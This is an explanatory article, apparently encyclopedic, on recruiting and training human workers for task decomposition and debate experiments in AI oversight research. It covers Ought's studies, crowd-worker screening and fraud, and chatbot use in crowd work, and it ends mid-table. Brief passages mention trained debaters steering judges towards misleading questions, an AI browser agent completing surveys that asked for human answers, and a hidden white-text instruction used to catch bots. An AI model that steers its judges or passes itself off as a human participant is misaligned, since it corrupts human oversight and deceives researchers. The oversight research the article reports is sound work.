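# Recruitment, Training and Practice of Human Workers in Task Decomposition Experiments

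## How human decomposition experiments work and where the workers come in

Task decomposition experiments test whether a group of people can solve a hard problem when each person handles one small piece of it and nobody sees the whole. Most come from research on AI oversight, where several proposals for supervising very capable systems rely on the hope that someone who cannot judge a long, difficult piece of work can still judge many short, easy pieces of it. This idea is usually called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the San Francisco non-profit that ran many of the early experiments, describes it as splitting sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought had earlier written that the individuals doing the pieces "don't know the big picture", which is the condition that makes the experiments difficult.

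Suppose someone is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses, an example Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, used in a 2019 talk. One worker lists the factors discussed in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, reading only those posts. Another lists the factors in the most recent clinical trial. A third, who hasn't seen the posts or the trial, gets a comparison of surgery and glasses on those factors and recommends a decision. Anyone can check the two lists by reading the same pages. Stuhlmüller thought the recommendation was still too hard to check directly, so more workers would have to split it again. The resulting branching structure is a decomposition tree, and each piece of work in it is a node. The protocol is the set of rules for who sees what, who may ask what and how the answers combine.

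Taken to its limit, such a tree becomes a theoretical model called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In this model, a person has a machine that answers any subquestion exactly as that person would with the same machine at hand. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it matters because one proposed way of training AI, iterated amplification, aims at a system that approximates it, and how useful that system would be depends on what a tree of people could work out. A small tree of hired people is the nearest thing anyone can run, though it is made up of different people who signed up rather than copies of one person.

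One person can also play every node in turn, as in Ought's first informal trials, but that person remembers the other nodes. In 2018 Ought therefore planned sessions with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when the nodes are actually isolated from each other.

### Splitting the task and splitting the check

Ought's first multi-person experiments used factored generation, in which workers split a task and build an answer from the parts. For example, workers asked to find all the nouns in a sentence have to produce a list of nouns. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, nearly all on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In most sessions, a worker had about 90 seconds per node. A question that one person answers in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the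 groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the short sessions and expected the same people to solve many more questions with extra time.

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which workers divide up the checking of an answer. For the question about nouns, the worker sees two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. Ought gave several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability from small pieces of work. Generation trees for any interesting task also turned out to be extremely large. Finally, a worked decomposition gives a machine learning system an example of good behaviour, but a system that cannot copy the example exactly also needs feedback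 on which of its own imperfect attempts is better, which a choice between two answers provides.

The switch also changed what workers have to do. In generation, a worker has to invent a split and assemble the results, while in evaluation the worker has to question and choose, often with someone trying to mislead them. A person could be good at one and poor at the other, so a finding about the workers in the 2018 sessions does not necessarily hold for those in 2019.

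### The 2019 game

Ought wanted to study how a weak judge can supervise experts who know more. Real experts are scarce, so it made artificial ones by letting only some participants read a text.

1. Two participants, the experts, read a whole text, for instance a music review from the magazine Pitchfork. A third, the judge, may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so never sees the full review.
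2. The judge receives a root question, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album, together with two answers. An honest expert has written one of them. A malicious expert has written the other, which is wrong but meant to sound plausible.
3. The judge may choose at once, or may first put follow-up questions to the experts, up to six in all.
4. Each follow-up question again draws an honest and a malicious answer, and a different judge has to decide between them. The new judge works under the same limits and may ask further questions.
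5. A branch ends when some judge chooses without asking anything. The choice then goes back up to the judge who asked.

The experts may lie about anything except quotations from the text and where those quotations appear. Without that exception, the judges would have no evidence they could trust.

Stuhlmüller's talk included a worked example about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The root question was whether, according to the Wikipedia article, the plan could have worked. One answer was that it could not, because the approach had fundamental problems. The other was that it could have, had military commanders not opposed it. The two answers look equally good to someone who has not read the article, so the judge asks for the best argument for one of them and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built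 a boat from the same material. Another judge takes over the question of how strong that argument is, and the experts disagree about whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. At the lowest level, a judge compares two quotations. In one, the makers find the material bulletproof; in the other, they build a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The judge can see which quotation settles the point without knowing anything else about the project.

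The protocol succeeds only if judges consistently pick the honest answer, even against a strong malicious expert. By late 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could do this. It had found, among other things, that good questioning strategies did not emerge from play alone.

The game also needs many participants. If a judge asks all six questions and each of the six new judges does the same, the tree contains 43 judgements across the first judge and the two levels below. When the pool of participants is small, organisers have to be careful not to assign anyone to the same tree twice.

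In a follow-up, Ought (2020) removed the questioning. An expert wrote an argument about a film review as a small tree of claims and quotations, and another expert added rebutting quotations. Each participant saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim failed.

### Where the workers affect the result

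The rules of the 2019 game set what a judge may read and how many questions the judge may ask, but not which questions the judge thinks of or how closely the judge reads the replies. Who is selected as a judge therefore matters from the start. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) thought it likely that people differ in their ability to judge debates, but left open whether researchers can find a reliable way to select good judges. In Ought's 2020 experiment, judges gave widely different estimates for the same step based on the same evidence.

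Instructions, including those for the experts, also shape the result. Stuhlmüller's honest experts were told to be as accurate as possible, and his malicious experts were told they would win if the judge accepted an answer that a reader of the whole article would clearly recognise as wrong. When the talk's moderator asked whether the honest expert was also rewarded, Stuhlmüller replied that for the time being Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing". That may have worked well with people who cared about the research, but it is a weaker assumption for strangers working for pay.

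Splitting questions is a skill that improves with practice, so the same protocol might score differently in its first month and its sixth. After the 2018 sessions, Ought wanted a mostly constant group of participants who could build up this skill. Fatigue and hurry can reduce performance. Ought found that the 90-second limit made people frantic and perhaps made the problem harder than necessary, and it came to prefer limits on the number of characters. Experienced groups also share conventions that newcomers don't know. In the 2018 sessions, each subquestion had a time budget, and participants had to decide whether a worker with time left over should use it or return it. Once a group has agreed on this, its members can sometimes infer from an unused budget that the worker saw no useful way to go on.

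A tree can magnify small differences between workers. If the root answer is right only when ten judgements are all right, and mistakes are independent, workers who are right 95% of the time will get the root right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Workers who are right 90% of the time will do so about 35% of the time. Actual experiments are messier, and mistakes may affect true and false claims differently. In Ought's 2020 design, a true claim failed if judges wrongly rejected even one step, but they also needed to catch only one bad step to reject a false claim.

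Irving and Askell suspected something similar of debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They suggested that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability, so it would work with judges above some threshold and fail with those below it. They offered this only as an intuition and noted that the threshold might differ greatly between questions. If they are right, two competent research groups could run the same protocol with slightly different people and reach opposite conclusions.

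### The protocol or the people

Suppose twenty workers play fifty trees and pick the honest answer in forty-five. That result doesn't show whether twenty other people under the same rules would also have picked it in forty-five, or in only thirty.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents the people as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. M is a procedure that can put questions to H, and M(H) is the outcome. Irving uses this notation for theoretical work on debate, but it also fits experiments if M(H) stands for the share of root questions answered correctly. An experiment measures M(H₁) for the one group that took part, while a claim about the protocol concerns M(H) for many possible groups. If a second group, H₂, would produce a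 different M(H), there is a worker effect.

Researchers usually also want to know whether M beats some simpler procedure B, such as one person answering alone. The advantage M(H) − B(H) may change from group to group, which is a protocol–worker interaction. This case is more awkward because even a fair comparison of two protocols within one group may not hold in another.

A study from outside decomposition gives some indirect evidence that the worry matters in practice. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.52 human turns, compared with 5.60 for those that ended in a wrong one, and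 participants did best when they did not consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, which would raise the score without any oversight of the model.

The turn counts alone do not prove this explanation, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations. But the pattern did not appear in a second test, which asked about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants could hardly have known those answers beforehand. If the explanation is right, a group with different general knowledge would have gained a different amount from the same procedure. Ought's reading tasks depend less on what participants already know. In the 2020 experiment, participants who saw only the claim about a film review guessed correctly 20 times out of 51, no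 better than chance.

### Why results about people still matter

Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role partly because no AI system could yet hold a real debate in natural language. Models can now play the experts and often the judge, but they are not always good substitutes for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI models in the same role did not improve.

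Safety arguments also still rely on human judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might one day argue that a system trained through debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges would actually face. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out in training, so they worry about systematic error. The kind of question matters too, because Irving points out that trained debaters may steer judges towards strange questions, and people who are seldom wrong on ordinary questions could be wrong on many of those.

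Decomposition does not remove the need for the assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some subtasks will still require judgements on which experts disagree, and leaves open to what extent the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for experiments with human participants to test whether small disturbances change the outcome of an oversight protocol. Swapping one worker for another is one such disturbance. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their argument to secure, and they propose finding "the right number and type of judges" as one remedy.

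## Who is recruited: volunteers, crowd workers, contractors and specialists

Ought recruited its first workers from its own circle, at OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment) and similar organisations. Its seven sessions in 2018 took a total of about 50 hours of participants' time. Stuhlmüller later explained that Ought had kept to a small group who knew the research background because "it's easy to do busywork that doesn't tell you anything" about the real question. Ought wanted feedback on the set-up more than data, and it changed the experiments a lot from week to week. Stuhlmüller thought that scaling up at any earlier point would have been a mistake.

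This makes sense for finding faults in a design, because a participant who knows why a time limit exists can tell whether it makes the work hard in the way intended. But these participants are a poor basis for claims about judges in general, because they were few, had other jobs, were probably better than most at abstract reasoning, and presumably wanted the research to succeed.

During 2019 Ought moved to paid contractors. It offered $25 an hour for remote work at any time of day, and hoped each person would work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months. It expected language skills to matter more than skills in mathematics or engineering. So many people applied that Ought temporarily took the advertisement down. By October more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, three times the total for all seven 2018 sessions.

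Ought had wanted a steady group of participants since the 2018 sessions, and it needed far more hours of work than volunteers could give. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes one tree on which 22 participants completed 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the root question.

The 60 participants worked 150 hours in total, an average of two and a half hours each, which is half the minimum Ought had hoped for. A core group probably did much more than that and many others very little, so the number of well-practised judges may have been much smaller than 60. Ought gave the job of devising questioning strategies to its own staff, because it concluded that devising good ones takes concentrated time from a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic. Under that plan, a result would reflect the staff who wrote the strategy as well as the contractors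 who carried it out.

### How the pools differ

Experiments can also recruit crowd workers or specialists. Crowd workers take small paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, or Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was for years the best known of these platforms. Specialists are people who know the subject, such as physicists or programmers. The table shows the usual pattern, which has many exceptions.

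| | Volunteers | Crowd workers | Contractors | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Uneven, though often high among research insiders | Very uneven, and dependent on the platform | Moderate to high at entry, then rising with practice | High in their subject, not necessarily at splitting questions |
| Motivation | Interest in the research | Pay per task, which rewards speed | Hourly pay, sometimes with interest in the research | Fees or professional interest |
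| Turnover | High outside a core group | High unless researchers invite people back | Low over a few months | Low, but few hours available |
| Cost | No wages, but few hours | Lowest per hour, not always per usable answer | $25 an hour at Ought in 2019 | Usually the highest |
| Knowledge of the aims | Often detailed | Little, though many know standard tasks | Grows over time | Whatever the researchers explain |
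| Room for training | Good if they return | Usually a few minutes | Weeks or months | Good, but expensive |

Crowd work can cost more than the hourly wage because many responses can be unusable. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, aimed to pay $12 an hour on a platform where the median wage was $2.54. Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025), in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, cite two Mechanical Turk studies by Dupuis and colleagues in which only 12.4% and 31.3% of responses were usable. At $12 an hour, if 31.3% of the work is usable, an hour of usable work costs roughly $38, more than Ought paid its contractors.

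Broader evidence supports this. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. Platforms that recruit their own members directly charged more per person but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. This finding favors Prolific, which paid for the study.

Workers' motivation affects which kinds of cheating to expect. In *Mechanical Turk*, an essay on the decline of data from the platform, Gureckis guesses that some early workers did tasks much as other people do crosswords, while people who depend on the income learn to finish them as fast as possible. He suggests that researchers might do better with unpaid volunteers who find the task interesting, since nobody has a reason to write a program that fakes unpaid work. Ought's contractors seem to have fallen in between. They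 worked for money, but Ought thanked them for hiding jokes in their malicious answers and for holding its staff accountable.

Specialists may already know what the protocol is meant to withhold. A music critic who has read a Pitchfork review knows too much to serve as a weak judge of it, even if the rules let judges read only a few characters. Specialists are safer in the role of expert, or on nodes that need their skill. OpenAI also moved away from crowd workers in its debate experiments, partly for reasons other than subject knowledge.

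### The Relay experiment

Ought learned its clearest lesson about recruitment from Relay, an experiment that arranged people in a line instead of a tree. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor at Ought, ran it from September to November 2018. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers.

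The first player saw only the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a second player took over the notes and code, followed by a third. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm. Reading a hard problem could use up most of a turn, so players could make progress only by leaving each other small, clear jobs.

In the final count, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. At the end of 2018, Ought had counted 98 users, 281 turns and about 47 hours, with the same 40 problems and four solutions.

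Players solved only four of the forty problems, but they gave most problems little time. On the 2018 figures, the average problem received seven turns, or about 70 minutes. Ought thought a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem and expected the relay to be much slower. Many of the 36 unsolved problems were therefore unfinished. Some chains came close. On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, players took thirteen turns and reached an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. They solved another problem, Prize Strings, in three turns.

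The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They had to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. By then the code was long and the problem complicated, and ten minutes was little time to find one bad line in someone else's work. The bug probably contributed to the failure, but it may not have been the only obstacle.

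This looks like a drawback of splitting the work, since one programmer working for an afternoon might well have found the mistake. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that needed no understanding of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also tended to need several attempts to get used to the format.

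But the players' skill varied greatly, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the problems alone with any amount of time. Relay had no comparison group working alone, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the effect of the ten-minute turns. The relay solved 10% of the problems. If the same volunteers would have solved 60% working alone for 70 minutes each, then splitting the work greatly lowered the success rate, but if they would have solved only 10%, it didn't lower it at all.

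The successes are also hard to interpret. A chain may have succeeded because its players divided the problem well, or because one strong programmer happened to take the decisive turn. A small number of the 103 volunteers also did much of the work. Ought responded by moving to teams whose members knew each other. That makes it easier to trust inherited code, but it doesn't show whether a team could have solved the problem without dividing it.

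### What screening selects for

Researchers can screen people before hiring them by setting a qualification test, giving a short trial of the real work, or checking a platform's records. The records they usually check are a worker's approval rating (the share of past tasks that clients accepted) and total number of accepted tasks.

Kummerfeld tested how well a Mechanical Turk worker's approval rating and number of accepted tasks predict good work. He sorted workers into 15 groups by these two measures, with about 15 people per group on each of two tasks. One task was to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word text, and the other was to rate how positive or negative ten short pieces of text were.

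Workers with approval ratings below 99% did poorly on both the marking and rating tasks, with fewer than a quarter reaching an acceptable standard on the marking task. Above 99%, workers with more accepted tasks did better at marking, but on the rating task the least and most experienced workers outperformed those in the middle. One person could move a group's score by about seven percentage points, so the drop in performance below 99% is more reliable than the exact relationship between experience and performance on either task.

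Workers also selected themselves by returning tasks. On the marking task, 216 workers finished, while 657 opened it and gave it back. Workers in the best-scoring groups gave it back most often, so experienced workers may have seemed skilled partly because they recognised which tasks to avoid. A decomposition experiment that lets people skip nodes has the same problem, because the judges who remain on a hard node may be those who feel confident about it or haven't noticed that it is hard.

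Selecting workers by their records also favours people used to short jobs without context. Kummerfeld estimated that workers took about 2.25 months at 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours, to reach 5,000 accepted tasks, a common requirement. That averages about 140 seconds per task, and most of the work is badly paid. This experience might help with individual nodes, but it gives workers good reason to hurry and little practice at asking a witness good questions.

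A high rating is also tied to an account, which someone else may take over. Wang and colleagues found Facebook groups where people sold or rented Mechanical Turk accounts with good records. Gureckis points out that trusted accounts are worth more to buyers when they give access to better-paid work.

Comprehension tests are closer to the actual work. In one of Gureckis's studies, participants who missed any question about the instructions had to read them again. About 16% of the 300 participants needed more than three rounds, and one needed 22. In another, nearly 40% failed simple questions about physical objects. Tests like these catch people who aren't paying attention, but the first test also lets through anyone who keeps trying.

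Kummerfeld instead prefers a short paid task that is open to almost everyone, followed by an invitation to those who do well. For judges, this could be a set of ten easy nodes, each with one honest and one malicious answer. The set would have to be long enough to screen out guessers. Someone who guesses every time has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so with several hundred applicants, quite a few guessers would get in.

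Any such filter also changes what the result means. If researchers accept only the best tenth of applicants, the success rate measures how well the protocol works with people of that ability. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since an AI developer could select its judges in the same way. But readers need to know what share of applicants failed the test, because a protocol that works with only one applicant in fifty is much harder to use than one that works with half.

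### Workers who have seen it before

Crowd workers who are new to a particular project may still know a lot about experiments. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) showed that the same workers are likely to take part in several related studies. CloudResearch, which recruits online participants, describes a small group of workers who do a very large share of the tasks and have seen the common psychological measures many times. Repeated exposure can change how they perform, reveal what a study is about and alter the size of the measured effect.

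The evidence comes from psychology and applies only partly to decomposition experiments, where practice with the protocol is often welcome and Ought paid for it. The problem is familiarity with the material, because a worker who has already answered a question about the same reading passage can judge a node using knowledge the rules were supposed to keep out. Workers who have played before may also learn what malicious answers usually look like, and then choose correctly without following the evidence.

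Chandler and colleagues also warn that researchers exclude participants too eagerly. They recommend using the platform's tools to choose people in advance and to invite the same people back. In a decomposition experiment, that would let researchers keep experienced judges while making sure none of them sees the same text twice.

### When the worker is not one unaided person

Assigning nodes to different accounts does not guarantee that different people will work on them. In two Mechanical Turk studies from 2022, Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the accounts in the first and more than half in the second probably belonged to people running several accounts. In the first study, a single person appeared to control as many as 57 accounts. In the second, the software had stored a random four-digit code in each participant's browser, and many supposedly different workers came back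 with the same code.

When one person works under several accounts, the result in most surveys is bad data. In a decomposition tree it can break the protocol, since the same person may judge both a question and the subquestion below it. Researchers who give a node to three workers and take a majority vote may be counting one person's opinion three times.

Language models create a similar problem on a larger scale. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) estimates that about a third of 161 Prolific workers used a model to summarise scientific abstracts in 2023, when these tools were still fairly new.

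Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, accepting only people with approval ratings above 98%. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using a language model, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. In August 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close on September 30, in a notice quoted by CloudResearch's *Connect*. The figures still matter for judging older results, and some of the same people may now be working elsewhere.

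The lower figure for Prolific has some support. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 participants in mid-2025, and about 9% of them gave answers they probably hadn't typed themselves. According to Stanford GSB, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used language models in some of their survey work. The two figures are compatible because someone who sometimes uses a model won't use it in every study.

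Programs that complete a whole study on their own seem to be much rarer. Gordon and colleagues detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform, and most looked like old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detector recognised all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

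Chatbot use could damage a decomposition study more than these percentages suggest, because a chatbot removes the limits on what a judge knows. Each node is designed to contain everything a person needs to answer it, which makes it easy to paste into a chatbot. If the text is public, the model may have been trained on it. In Ought's example about the aircraft carrier made of ice, a judge could ask a chatbot that was probably trained on the Wikipedia article the rules forbid the judge to read.

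Suppose judges pick the honest answer 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with a chatbot. If 9% of them use one, the average rises only to about 63%. At the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, it rises to about 85%, which makes the protocol look far better than it is. In practice, the effect on accuracy may be less consistent. Suspected cheaters in the keystroke study outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct, against 90.9% for the rest). Perhaps they let a model write their longer answers and clicked through the rest themselves. A judge who did this would submit fluent subquestions but choose carelessly between the answers.

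Chatbot use also makes voting less effective at removing errors, because workers who consult similar chatbots are likely to make the same mistakes. Veselovsky and colleagues found that model-written summaries resembled each other more than human-written ones did.

#### Checks and their limits

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and 28 of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of language model use. Speed is an unreliable clue, though. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models typically took longer than the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

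Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. When Veselovsky and colleagues did so and also showed the text as an image, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of 31 workers flagged by strict criteria admitted using AI. Xu and Malkin found that logging copied and pasted text was more useful than asking afterwards, especially when someone copied the question and then pasted a long answer from elsewhere. They advise against blocking copy and paste. On Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of answers under a block were useless, and some participants appeared to have switched off the code that enforced it.

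No single check catches all AI use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, hid an instruction in white text that told any program reading the page to mention hazelnuts. Sixteen participants did, and only two of them had received a low score from an automatic test for bots. Rilla and colleagues also warn that people may change their behaviour because they expect to meet AI in a study. A judge who suspects that both experts are chatbots may stop treating their answers as coming from one honest person and one dishonest person.

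Newer tools that operate a web browser by themselves leave different traces. Xu and Malkin tried three of them in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every survey, and Anthropic's Claude refused whenever the survey asked for human answers, but Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 such surveys. When Claude did fill in a form, it produced neither paste events nor ordinary keystrokes, so a researcher who looked only for pasting would have missed it. These results may not hold for later versions.

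Decomposition experiments can add their own checks. Researchers can use texts that have never been online, so that they won't be in a chatbot's training data. They can also include a few nodes whose text doesn't contain the answer. Unaided judges should do no better than chance on these, so a judge who keeps getting them right has probably found information elsewhere. Neither check would catch a judge who asks a chatbot to reason about the text on the screen. To detect that, researchers would need to watch people work, in live sessions or through screen recordings, which is much easier to arrange with twenty contractors than with a thousand crowd workers.

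## Instructions and training

Researchers have to decide how much to teach their workers. William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, described three kinds of worker who might fill each node of HCH, a theoretical tree in which a person consults copies of themselves.

Bob is an untrained worker who takes jobs on Mechanical Turk. He reads a question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other workers, though nobody has taught him how to split a question. Anyone who trusts the resulting tree of questions and answers has to trust that Bob means well, that he reasons roughly as other people do, and that someone reading his plain-language messages would notice if something went wrong.

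Another is a lookup table. A research team led by Alice writes out 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, it adds the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. A computer then takes the place of the person at the node, finding the question in the table and following the entry.

A worker with an overseer's manual falls between these. Alice's team writes a guide to splitting questions, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team has also tested the manual with many people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do. Saunders compared this with translation. Nobody could write down the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them. Bob likewise replaces a table that would be too long to write.

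An experiment would measure something different in each case. With untrained workers, it measures what people do under the protocol by default, so the choice of platform could decide the result. With a lookup table, there are no workers to vary, and a failure means that an entry is wrong or missing. With a manual, the experiment measures the manual together with the people who learned from it, and a wrong answer may come from a flaw in the manual or from someone misreading it. In Irving's notation, where H stands for the people and M(H) for the outcome, H now means people who have studied one particular manual, so rewriting a chapter changes H.

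Saunders thought the picture of the untrained worker left out the design work that Alice's team does beforehand, which is an important reason to hope that such a system could be safe. A commenter objected that relying on this work gives up much of the approach's appeal. A system that learns to reason as people do might cope with problems its designers never foresaw. But if Alice's team has to foresee every kind of question and write down how to handle it, the researchers have done the hard thinking in advance, and Bob mostly applies their solutions.

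Saunders partly agreed. He replied that a person with a manual can still notice a misspelt question and answer it sensibly, where a lookup table would fail. The team can also make a table more robust by adding material, such as misspelt versions of every question or a thousand extra sanity checks. He thought this made the problem easier than solving everything in advance, though still tricky. He also conceded that when each worker sees very little text, the worker has little to notice or correct.

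The objection also applies to small experiments. If researchers wrote a guide to album reviews so thorough that almost anyone who followed it would pick the honest answer, the experiment would mainly show that the researchers understand album reviews. A fairer test would include questions they didn't have in mind when they wrote the guide.

### What Ought's players came up with

Ought initially gave participants in its 2019 game little training. It gave them the rules and feedback on how they did, and expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as more people tried to win. Some interesting norms and tactics did emerge, but Ought concluded that this was not the most effective way to develop strategies, and gave two reasons.

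Many of the participants' strategies suited only the game's particular rules and Pitchfork reviews. Ought found this understandable but unhelpful, since it wanted methods that would also work on open-ended questions. If a player noticed that reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last paragraph, asking for that paragraph every time might win many games, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a medical trial or a contract.

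The other reason was that the task required concentrated work, which occasional players could not give. Even Ought's staff found it hard to devise good strategies.

Ought's update gives no scores to support this finding, which rests on the staff's opinion of the strategies they saw. Better feedback might have led to better strategies. On the tree that ran for more than two months without an answer at the root, participants asked 42 subquestions but had no final result to show which had been worth asking. Ought later introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This lets participants finish a tree, which they must do before researchers can tell whether a strategy reliably picks the right answer.

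### Four strategies and a worked example

Ought listed four of the strategies it had seen. In one of them, Erol Can Akbaba's claim validation, the judge splits each expert's answer into separate claims, asks the experts for evidence on each claim, and then asks them to argue about whose evidence is better.

In an invented example, the text is a review of a folk band's second album, and the root question is what the reviewer thinks of the album. The honest expert answers that the reviewer likes the songs but thinks the recording spoils them, while the malicious expert answers that she likes the recording but finds the songs weak.

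1. The judge splits the answers into claims. Here there are two disagreements, one about the songs and one about the recording.
2. The judge asks for the best evidence about the songs. The honest expert quotes "the strongest songs this band has written". The malicious expert quotes "half the tunes evaporate before the chorus". Both sentences are in the review, because the rules forbid inventing quotations.
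3. The judge asks which quotation is better evidence. The honest expert points out that the sentence about the tunes refers to the band's first album, and quotes the sentence before it as proof. A new judge needs to read only those two sentences to see who is right.
4. The judge repeats both questions for the recording. The honest expert quotes a complaint that the singers sound as if they were behind a wall, and the malicious expert finds nothing as clear.

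The judge has used four of the six permitted questions and can now choose the honest answer with some confidence. The method works here because the two answers contradict each other on points that a sentence or two can settle. It would work less well if one expert said the reviewer recommends the album despite its faults and the other said she finds it disappointing despite its merits. Each expert could support every claim with an accurate quotation, and the judge would still have to decide how much the faults mattered to the reviewer.

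Malicious credences, by Liam Donovan, has the judge ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of each answer are likely to mislead, and what evidence would help the judge most. A liar can state any probability, so the judge learns little from the probabilities alone. Asking for the misleading parts is probably more useful. In the example, it would give the honest expert an early chance to say that the sentence about the tunes is about a different album.

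Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Saunders proposed a simple strategy in which the judge always asks the experts how to choose between the two answers, then does what they recommend. The judge needs hardly any training because the experts supply the instructions as needed. But the malicious expert can also propose a procedure, such as counting the flattering adjectives, so another judge may have to decide which procedure to trust.

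In Saunders's factored justification, each expert starts by setting out a complete argument for an answer as a hierarchy of claims in a standard format. The judges then check the two arguments. Because the experts have already split the question, judges have less to devise themselves than under the other strategies. Mati Roy, who helped to manage Ought's contractors, worked on a version called factored explanation.

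Ought thought that none of the four was enough alone but that each contained something worth developing. The staff who took over the work aimed for strategies that should consistently select the right answer and also work outside reading comprehension. Participants would then test how well people could carry out these strategies, starting with single-layer trees.

The experiment Ought published in January 2020 resembles factored justification. Its judges only rated single steps of a finished argument and wrote no subquestions, so differences in workers' skill at splitting questions can't affect the score. The score also doesn't measure whether the workers could have split the question themselves.

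### Training by example

The best evidence on how much instruction improves people's work comes from outside decomposition research, so it is all indirect. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) ran the trial closest to decomposition, reported in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that usually take several web searches to answer, and asked them to write down each step they took, including the unsuccessful ones.

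The researchers assigned workers to five groups in rotation. The control group went straight to the five test questions, while the other four groups first worked with two practice questions.

| Training | Workers who started | Accuracy per test question | Finished all tasks | Average cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 397 | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solve two practice questions | 372 | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
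| Solve them, then see an expert's solution to each | 372 | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 362 | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 369 | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

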